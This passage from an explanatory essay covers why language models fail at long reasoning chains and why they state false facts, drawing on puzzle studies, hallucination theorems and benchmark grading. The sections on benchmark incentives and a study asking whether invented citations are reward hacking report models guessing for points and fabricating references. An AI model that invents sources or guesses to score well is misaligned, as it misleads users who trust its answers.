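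Accumulated errors are a less likely explanation for the failures on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, yet most of the models failed. To succeed only 1% of the time over 11 moves, a model would have to get about a third of its moves wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but typically made its first illegal move in River Crossing after about four. That is too few moves for small errors to add up, so it was probably choosing its moves badly. The researchers suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web.

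These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report high accuracy on easy versions and a rapid drop beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They take an abrupt drop as a sign that a model is matching patterns, because they expect accuracy to fall gradually with real algorithmic reasoning. That doesn't follow, because the formula for accumulated error, which is also in their paper, predicts an abrupt drop even for a model that applies the right algorithm with a small constant error rate.

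### The objections to the Apple study

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen has said that it was a joke and contained mistakes. The revised version corrects two of them, a miscount of tokens per move and a wrong assumption about how often the models had to write out the full list of moves. Even so, some of its objections are good.

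Lawsen argued that the models failed because they reached their token limit. At roughly 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, so the models could not have written out the solutions to larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit.

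A better version of this objection is that the models stopped when they could have continued. Lawsen quotes one output that reads, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The blogger Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, says that in his own tests, models decided early on that hundreds of steps were too many and didn't attempt them. This could well explain why the chains of thought got shorter, but it can't explain all the failures, because the simulator found illegal moves in what the models did write. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

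Lawsen is right about River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and the original study marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues now use fewer than six pairs. Their main result for this puzzle still holds, because models began failing at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved.

Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so the models may have worked on a requirement that the simulator didn't check. This seems a fair criticism of the Blocks World results, and the researchers don't address it in their replies to critics.

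DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when run at temperature zero, which removes chance from its choice of tokens, so chance alone does not explain the failure. On the Tower of Hanoi it did slightly worse at that setting, failing at 8 disks instead of 9. Lowering the temperature is therefore not a reliable way to get a long chain right.

Lawsen also asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote a short function that prints the solution for 15 disks, with what he calls very high accuracy, though he says he couldn't afford enough trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about whether a model can reason through the steps. The program shows that a model can state the method, while the list of moves tests whether it can carry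 out 255 steps in a row. Someone who just needs the moves is better off asking for the program and running it.

Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would write 10,000 tokens without an error less than 37% of the time. He notes that others had presented this kind of reasoning as a fundamental limit on language models, and cites *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri, Lu and colleagues on the limits of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. That paper is now out of date because it predates reasoning models. The arithmetic is still correct for any fixed error rate, but it can't be used to work out how low the error rate can go. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 at multiplication shows how far the rate can fall from one model to the next.

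### Knowing the method and carrying it out

A model can fail at a long task because it has no workable method or because it makes a mistake while applying one. A reader can often recognize a bad method from its outline, but a mistake in applying a good method can be in any step.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate errors in finding a solution method from errors in carrying it out by putting the method in the prompt. This barely helped with either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Since the models did not have to find the method, the remaining errors were presumably in carrying it out.

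In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also gave the models the solution method, and had them write down the position after every move. This showed whether a model had picked the wrong move, or had picked the right one but recorded the result wrongly. Most of the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made on the Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves, while most of its errors on Checker Jumping were wrong records of the board.

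When the models got the board wrong with 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one to a long row of blue ones. The models that Dai and Fan asked to count rows of identical items had the same trouble. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to make them distinct, but they haven't tested this.

One mistake may also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that models get worse over long tasks because their earlier mistakes become part of the text from which they produce the next step. This makes recovery less likely, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless chain, because $e_i$ only covers cases where every step before $i$ is right. After one error in a chain, more are likely, including some that don't follow from the first.

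Correct steps seem to help in the same way. Pushkin and Abbé had models predict eight moves at a time. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, its accuracy stayed high for the rest. The effect was weaker in o4-mini, which usually became less accurate the further it got from the starting position.

Error rates may rise with the length of the chain even when no earlier step is wrong. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a jumbled list of equalities, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. Their main tests used up to 144 variables. The depth of a question is the smallest number of equalities needed to connect its two variables.

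DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning got about 4% of questions wrong at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3, which is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Any two variables connected by a chain are equal, so the right answer at these depths is always yes, and the model must mostly have answered no at depths 2 and 3. A confident "no, these aren't connected" from a model that wrote no steps is therefore very weak evidence.

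A version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got only about 0.04% of questions wrong at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. The error rate rises faster than the simple formula predicts. If every link carried the same risk, 0.04% over three links would become about 0.09% over seven, and the measured rate is more than eight times that. Zheng and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but five depths are too few to establish that, and the deeper questions may also have required more searching through the list. Still, a model's error rate on chains of three steps is not a safe guide to its error rate on chains of seven.

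Two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on and GPT-5-mini, did better. With 144 variables, both had error rates of about 1% on the hardest lists, compared with about 3.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Zheng and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 made more errors when it answered ten questions about the same list in one conversation than when each question was asked in a separate conversation. Users can easily start a new conversation for each question that depends on careful reasoning.

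### Splitting up the task and taking votes

If long chains fail because errors accumulate, one solution is to check each step before going on to the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes over a million moves with 20 disks. According to Pushkin and Abbé, they split the puzzle into single moves and gave each one to a separate model call. For each move, they collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and they discarded answers that looked suspicious.

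Some arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, all wrong votes agree with each other, and voting stops when one answer leads by $k$. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and no voting, a model would have almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If each move needed a three-vote lead, the model would finish the 20-disk puzzle without error about 34% of the time. With a four-vote lead, it would do so about 99% of the time. Raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate per move by 99, so reliability grows much faster than the computation required.

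But voting only helps if the model is right more often than wrong at every step. If $p = 0.4$ and the required lead is three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single answer. Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checker Jumping. Most moves had almost no errors, but at a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had such steps at 15. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for one difficult move 100 times, it gave only two different answers. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% at every step, which is why voting works so well there.

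If someone checks a doubtful step by asking the model again and gets the same answer five times, the step may be right, or it may be one that the model reliably gets wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, handles hard steps by also starting the model from an earlier position. When the votes on a move disagree, LEAD takes new votes from runs of eight moves, some starting at the current position and others at the one before it. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

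With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which it couldn't solve with single steps and voting. It used about 7 million tokens to find 195 moves. The o4-mini and GPT-5.2 tests ran at low reasoning effort, so both models might do better at a higher setting. A user can apply the basic idea with little effort by opening a new conversation, giving the model the last line known to be right, preferably two or three lines before the doubtful one, and asking it to continue from there.

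The hard steps also differed a good deal between models, so a second model may correctly complete a step that the first reliably gets wrong. This evidence comes from only one puzzle.

### What writing out steps makes possible

All these methods depend on the model writing down its steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier theoretical results on what writing down the steps adds, and make an important qualification.

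A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but the number of steps it can do in sequence doesn't grow with the length of the question. Without a chain of thought, this limits it to a class of problems called TC⁰, which can be solved by circuits that can get wider as the problem grows, but not deeper.

Deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones is in TC⁰. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles probably is not, because the position after each shuffle depends on the one before. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer, however large, can answer every such question directly, though it may still be able to answer those with few enough shuffles.

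A chain of thought removes this limit. After each shuffle, the model can write down where the cups are and use that text as the starting point for the next. In theory, a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can compute anything a computer can.

But this only means that suitable connection strengths exist, not that training will find them. Kraus and colleagues prove that, under an idealised account of training and with a fixed vocabulary, a model that learns from short chains is only guaranteed to get longer ones right if the problem is in TC⁰. This is the same class of problems that the model could handle without writing anything. Real training isn't ideal, and real models learn from very long chains, so the proof doesn't show that they will fail. Still, because of this result, a model's ability to write out its steps is not enough reason to expect it to manage a chain much longer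 than those it learned from.

They attribute the trouble to copying long text with repeated parts, where it's easy to lose one's place, and to finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. If a derivation sets $x$ to 3, then 7, then 5, the model must later use the 5, although all three values are still in the text.

Both have a partial remedy. Giving each item a unique label makes it easier to keep one's place, and recording every change as "from 7 to 5" makes the latest value easier to work out. Kraus and colleagues prove that with enough labels and the right format, a transformer can learn to handle chains of any length, again under idealised training. They also got better answers from three existing open models by formatting prompts similarly. A user can easily ask for numbered lines, and for the old and new value whenever something changes, which also makes the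 answer easier to check.

### Finding the broken step

Sometimes a model visibly skips steps, writing that the pattern continues or that the remaining cases are similar, and then states a conclusion. The skipped steps may be correct, but nobody has worked through them, so the conclusion has no more support than a direct answer would. The reader can ask for the missing steps or work them out.

Readers can find other broken chains by checking whether something changes that should have stayed the same. Utsho and colleagues give an example with two jugs that hold up to 3 and 5 units of water. A model has 3 units in the first and 2 in the second, pours from one to the other, and writes that they now hold 1 and 5. The total has gone from 5 units to 6, so the step must be wrong, and a reader can see this without knowing how to solve the puzzle. Similarly, a Checker Jumping board with 13 checkers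 of each colour must always have 27 cells, so a reader can detect a missing checker by counting the cells. The constant might be the total in a budget, or the number of people who need a seat in a timetable.

Utsho and colleagues also list steps that break a stated rule, steps that contradict earlier ones, and wrong solutions that read fluently. The fluent solutions have no visible sign of a mistake, so the reader has to look for the error.

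Checking a few steps at random is a poor way to find it. If a chain of 200 steps contains one error, someone who checks 20 of them has a 10% chance of hitting it. It's usually much quicker to test whether the chain is still right at the halfway point. Suppose a model simplifies an expression like this:

1. $(x+3)^2 - (x-3)^2$
2. $x^2 + 6x + 9 - x^2 - 6x + 9$
3. $18$

All three lines should have the same value for any $x$. With $x = 2$, the first line is $25 - 1 = 24$ but the second is 18, so the error is between them. The model failed to change the signs of the last two terms when it removed the second bracket. The right answer is $12x$. The step from line 2 to line 3 is correct, so checking only that step would not have revealed the error.

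In a derivation of 32 steps, the reader can substitute a value of $x$ into the first line and the middle one, compare the results, and then repeat this on the half that contains the change. If there is only one error, five comparisons are enough to find the step. When the lines agree, it helps to try a second value of $x$, since two different expressions can be equal at one value. This method works wherever the lines should share some quantity. An argument in words often has no such quantity, but the reader can still pick out a claim halfway through that is easy to check on its own.

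Where no such test is available, the studies above suggest first checking long, repetitive lines that the model had to copy with a small change, and steps that use a value from much earlier, especially one that has changed since. These often aren't the steps that seem most difficult, and readers are most likely to skim them. Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, so the advice is less certain for legal arguments or proofs in ordinary language, but it takes little time to check that each quoted figure, condition and definition matches its latest version earlier in the text.

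The earliest error matters most, because later ones may only be consequences of it. Correcting only that line is risky, even if the rest looks sound. Every step that used the wrong line needs to be redone, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't contain the mistake.

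## Why models state false facts

A reader can redo a sum or check a derivation partway through, but can't recompute a date of birth, and a wrong date looks just like the right one. A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards them for guessing. As an example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his dissertation, without web search, and got three wrong titles with three wrong years. These tests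 date from May 2025, and newer models may do better on them, but the explanation doesn't depend on a particular model.

### Writing an answer and judging one

To write only valid answers, a model must assign all its probability to valid answers. Kalai and colleagues use this to connect writing answers with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They prove that if a model's probabilities poorly distinguish valid answers from invalid ones, the model must also write many invalid answers.

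Divide the plausible answers to a question into a set $V$ of valid answers, which includes "I don't know", and a set $E$ of errors. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to answers in $E$. Now set a sorting test. Half the items are valid answers drawn from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of mistakes. The other half are errors picked at random. To sort an item, look up the probability that the model gives it, and call it valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this rule sorts wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The theorem is

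$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the term is about 0.5%. (When the theorem covers many questions at once, $|V|$ is the largest number of valid answers to any of them and $|E|$ the smallest number of errors.)

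The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output made up of answers above the threshold and those same answers' share of the training text. If the model gives such answers 70% of the time and they make up 60% of the training text, $\delta$ is 0.1. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave these answers too much weight overall, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions.

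The proof has to account for only two kinds of sorting mistake. If a share $s$ of all possible errors lies above the threshold, each of those errors has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least $s$ of the model's output. If a share $r$ of the training text lies below the threshold, a model with small $\delta$ must also put about $r$ of its output there. Valid answers below the threshold can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem, since $s + r$ is twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

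The bound is nearly tight for a model that has learned how to write dates but not who was born when. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 and never says "I don't know". Each probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as an error and gets half the test wrong. No answer is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1 - 2/364$, or about 99.5%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%. The model is nearly always wrong even though it is perfectly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

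### Facts without a pattern

Some valid statements are easy to distinguish from invalid ones. Valid and invalid spellings, for example, differ in ways that a model can learn, so models rarely misspell words. The task is hard when the model is too limited to represent the difference. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. After "completely out of", it can't take into account whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Better models remove errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got the count right.

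A better model doesn't help with birthdays, because nothing else about a person indicates the date. If the training text doesn't contain it, the model can only guess or decline. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a case of arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

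Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. Suppose the text gives birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and three little-known people's once each. The singleton rate is then 3/10.

A result that goes back to Alan Turing explains why the error rate depends on facts seen only once. The share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. In the example, about 30% of further birthday questions would concern people the text never mentioned. The model goes wrong on these questions, even if it perfectly remembers the three birthdays it saw once.

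The $\sqrt{N}$ term corrects for chance and matters unless the training set is large. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it is about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method gets its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound much.

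A user usually can't look up a commercial model's singleton rate, because developers rarely publish the training text. But the theory suggests asking roughly how many separate documents are likely to state a recalled fact. Hundreds of pages give Einstein's birthday, but perhaps only one obituary gives a local councillor's, so someone who gets the councillor's birthday from a model without search should look it up.

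### Statements outside the training text

The birthday theorem extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) about a model that produces statements, with no questions and no option to say "I don't know". *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) restates the earlier result and then simplifies it.

In this framework, a source such as an encyclopedia produces statements at random, and a fact is any statement the source could produce. Everything else counts as a hallucination. Let $p(U)$ be the missing mass, the probability that the source's next statement is one that the training text doesn't contain. With a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, the share of the model's output that is false, $g(H)$, satisfies

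$$g(H) \ge p(U) - \text{Mis} - \frac{K(n+1)}{\epsilon\,|U|},$$

where $\text{Mis}$ measures miscalibration, $K$ is the largest possible number of facts, $n$ is the size of the training text and $|U|$ is the number of statements it doesn't contain. A well-calibrated model therefore hallucinates at about the rate of the missing mass, provided that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The last term grows with $n$, so the bound becomes useless for a large enough training text. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability.

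Das and Srivastava show that neither this extra assumption nor calibration is necessary. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since every statement in the text counts as a fact. They prove that the converse nearly always holds. At most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are facts, and the framework assumes that each is equally likely to be one, so any unseen statement the model might produce has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being a fact.

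They also show that if one in a million unseen statements is a fact, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are hallucinations. Making the model less calibrated or training it on more text doesn't help, as long as it still produces new statements.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum nobody has written down. The theorem describes what happens when a model has learned nothing that separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, so it doesn't show that nearly everything new a model writes is false.

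Das and Srivastava tested the idea by training very simple models, which predict each word from up to six earlier ones, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that people and other models classified as not being a review. Das and Srivastava say it's unclear whether this holds for modern language models. An incoherent review is also a very different kind of error from a wrong date.

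### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that these theorems do not prove that language models will always hallucinate, although people sometimes cite them as proof. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorem allows for this through $\delta$. Suppose the training text gives an answer to 60% of a set of birthday questions and "I don't know" for the rest. A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that response 100% of the time, compared with 40% in the text, so its $\delta$ is 0.6 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem rules out a model that closely matches its training text, is asked questions whose answers it couldn't have learned, and makes no errors.

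Pretraining produces models that match their training text, but post-training may not preserve this match. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and they contrast this with post-trained models, which may be less well calibrated. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for the assistants people use. It explains why a model starts out with a tendency to make things up, which developers can reduce by training the model to decline to answer.

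The theorem's other simplifications mostly make it understate the problem. Real training text contains falsehoods, which models repeat, and people ask questions unlike those in the training text. The theorem also counts a biography with ten false sentences as a single error, the same as a biography with one.

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the stronger claim that every computable model must hallucinate, however it is trained. They rely mainly on a diagonal argument, which Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) also set out in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. The argument starts with a list of all possible models and a list of all possible inputs. It defines the "true" answer to the first input as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second input as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model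 on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input.

The argument is valid, but it relies on a truth constructed specially to defeat the models, which need not resemble anything people ask about. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) gives a stronger version, in which every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs under one fixed truth. As the title indicates, the error rate can still be tiny, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven among the whole numbers from one to a million.

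Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a language model that always answers were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could add a list of corrections and make it right in every case, which is impossible. So any such model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

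In that proof the model may answer only yes or no. If it could also say "I don't know", it could avoid every false answer by declining the cases it can't settle. The diagonal argument doesn't allow for declining either, since it treats "I don't know" as one more answer and picks a truth that differs from it. Both arguments show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't show that a model able to decline must state falsehoods. They also have little bearing on facts such as birthdays, which would fit in a finite table.

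### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess when they could decline to answer, partly because of how tests are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing never scores less on average. For example, a blind guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

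Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 and ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

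They propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3 and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. In the example above, the model that guesses would drop from 64 to −44, while the one that declines would still score 60.

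Some human exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while all the others reward guessing. They also note that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores at least as well as declining to answer when a search finds nothing.

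The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows which behaviour earns the most points, not whether current models guess for that reason. Kalai and colleagues don't report testing this by changing the grading during training and measuring the result. Developers also train models specifically to hallucinate less, with some success.

Users can put a confidence threshold in their own prompts, but Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would follow it. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three wrong birthdays under a simpler instruction, to answer only if it knew.

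### Invented citations

References are a good test of the incentive account because an invented reference looks as convincing as a real one to any grader who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026) ran this test in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The study was preregistered, meaning that he fixed the predictions and analysis before collecting data. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for.

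Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but rarely cited ones, and a third about works that don't exist, so any citation in reply to these would be false. He tested 12 downloadable models, made up of three model families at four stages each: after pretraining, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and in their final form. Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer and didn't mention sources. A program checked the citations against databases, and a language model with web search then reviewed the ones the program couldn't confirm.

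When the prompt asked for citations, an estimated 74% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one invented citation, compared with 34% under the neutral prompt. The figure was 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer, so length explains only part of the rise. After Naboulsi added three more models, the estimates for post-trained models were 75% when the prompt asked for citations and 35% under the neutral prompt.

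This is partly because an answer with more citations has more chances to contain an invented one. In the 15-model analysis, asking for citations raised the odds of invention 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in models with only pretraining, or 2.28 times as much after adjusting for the number of citations. The three original pretrained models mostly cited nothing, so they had little opportunity to invent citations. This limits the comparison, and it also means their low rates don't contradict the theory that invention starts in pretraining. A fourth pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved much like a post-trained one, and its rate of invention rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

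Naboulsi's prediction for the incentive account failed. He expected post-training to raise invention most for real but obscure works, where he thought the incentive to invent would be strongest. Invention on those questions rose from about 5% after pretraining to 57% in the final models, but it rose about as much for well-known works. Across 15 models, the rise was slightly larger for well-known works. The original 12 models were too few to settle the question, but the larger set makes it fairly unlikely that he missed an effect of the size he predicted.

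The timing doesn't support the idea that models invent citations because training rewards well-sourced replies. Compared with the odds after pretraining, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times higher after training on example answers and about 17 times higher after each of the two later stages. Most of the change therefore came when the models learned to imitate examples, before any stage that scored or compared their own answers. But the examples may reflect a preference for well-sourced replies, so an indirect incentive is still possible.

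In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple judge on surface features such as the number and format of citations, with no information on whether the works existed. It picked the final model's answer over the pretrained model's in 86% of comparisons. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. A grader that rewards citing more sources would therefore favour models that invent more of them, but the experiment doesn't show that the graders used in training did this.

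Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, which seems right. The results fit the incentive account, but they fit about equally well with an explanation that doesn't involve reward: post-trained models follow the prompt, and a model that can't look up sources can only recall or invent them. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether models invent sources more or less often.

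The percentages are rough. The automatic check caught about 78% of the invented citations in a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, without a second labeller. Partway through the study, the check also began labelling a larger share of citations "fabricated", for unknown reasons. The effect of asking for citations is too large for these problems to explain, but the study covered only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so it is not direct evidence about the leading commercial ones.

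A user who asks such a model for sources and doesn't look them up may end up with more false statements than one who doesn't ask. By contrast, the prompt stating that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the number of citations almost in half compared with the neutral prompt. That leaves fewer references to check, but the remaining ones may still be wrong.

### How a model tells known names from unknown ones

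A model can decline to answer at the right times only if its internal activity differs between questions it can and can't answer. Interpretability researchers, who study this activity, have found such differences.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline to answer by default. Patterns of activity that represent "can't answer this question" switch on whenever the model is acting as an assistant, and names count as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other patterns that suppress this default, and the model answers that he plays basketball. Researchers could artificially change these patterns to make the model answer as if it knew things it didn't, or act as if it didn't know things it did.

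*Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) reports similar signals for athletes, films and other named things. By strengthening or weakening these signals, the researchers made a model refuse questions about things it had information on, and invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the signals in the model before it was trained as a chat assistant, and the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

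This helps explain how a post-trained model can avoid the bound that applies to pretrained ones. It also points to a weakness, since a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the particular fact requested. Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a paper when asked for one by a researcher whose name it recognised. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of the researcher's papers.

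It is less clear whether models have an internal signal for truth itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, argue that internal states reflect only how a model recalls knowledge, not whether the result is true. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model to separate true from false general statements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 on these statements but only 0.43 on citations, so it was useless for spotting invented ones. A classifier trained directly on citations scored 0.89 on citations from questions not used in training. The model's activity evidently differed between real and invented citations, but the difference could well be whether the model was recalling a reference or composing one, which would fit Cheang and colleagues' view.

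Users of a chat product can't see these signals, but they can allow for how the signals seem to work. The model may decline to answer when it doesn't know the name in the question. It is more likely to answer, whether or not it has the fact, when the name is famous and the detail is obscure, such as the title of a well-known scientist's dissertation. Obscure details about famous names are therefore the ones to look up first.

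## Reading a published hallucination rate

News articles and company announcements often report a model's hallucination rate, a single percentage for how readily it makes things up. That percentage means little unless the reader knows how the testers arrived at it. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) takes its figure for this new Google model from a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's results page for that benchmark, lists the model's rate as 11%.

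Most differences between published rates come from what the testers ask the model to do and what they divide the number of errors by.

### Four kinds of test

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, meaning the model has no documents or search engine and must recall the answer or decline.

In other tests, the model summarises a text, and a hallucination is a statement that the text doesn't support. The model can avoid these without knowing anything about the subject. Voss reports that on a leaderboard of simple summaries run by the company Vectara, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 3.3% in July 2026 and GPT-5.4 had 7%. These figures are second-hand. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the closed-book test, names a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model whose high hallucination rate makes its factual answers unreliable. Both results can be true because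 copying a date from a page is much easier than remembering it. A low rate on summaries also doesn't show that the source is right. If the text gives the wrong date, a summary that repeats it is faithful, and one that silently corrects it may count as a hallucination.

Even tests that use documents count hallucinations differently. In one that Artificial Analysis runs on medical records, AI graders check that an answer is complete and doesn't contradict the record, so an invented detail might pass if the record doesn't mention the matter. In Harvey LAB-AA, the company's version of a legal benchmark, graders compare each finished document with the source files, and a single material hallucination means no credit for the whole task.

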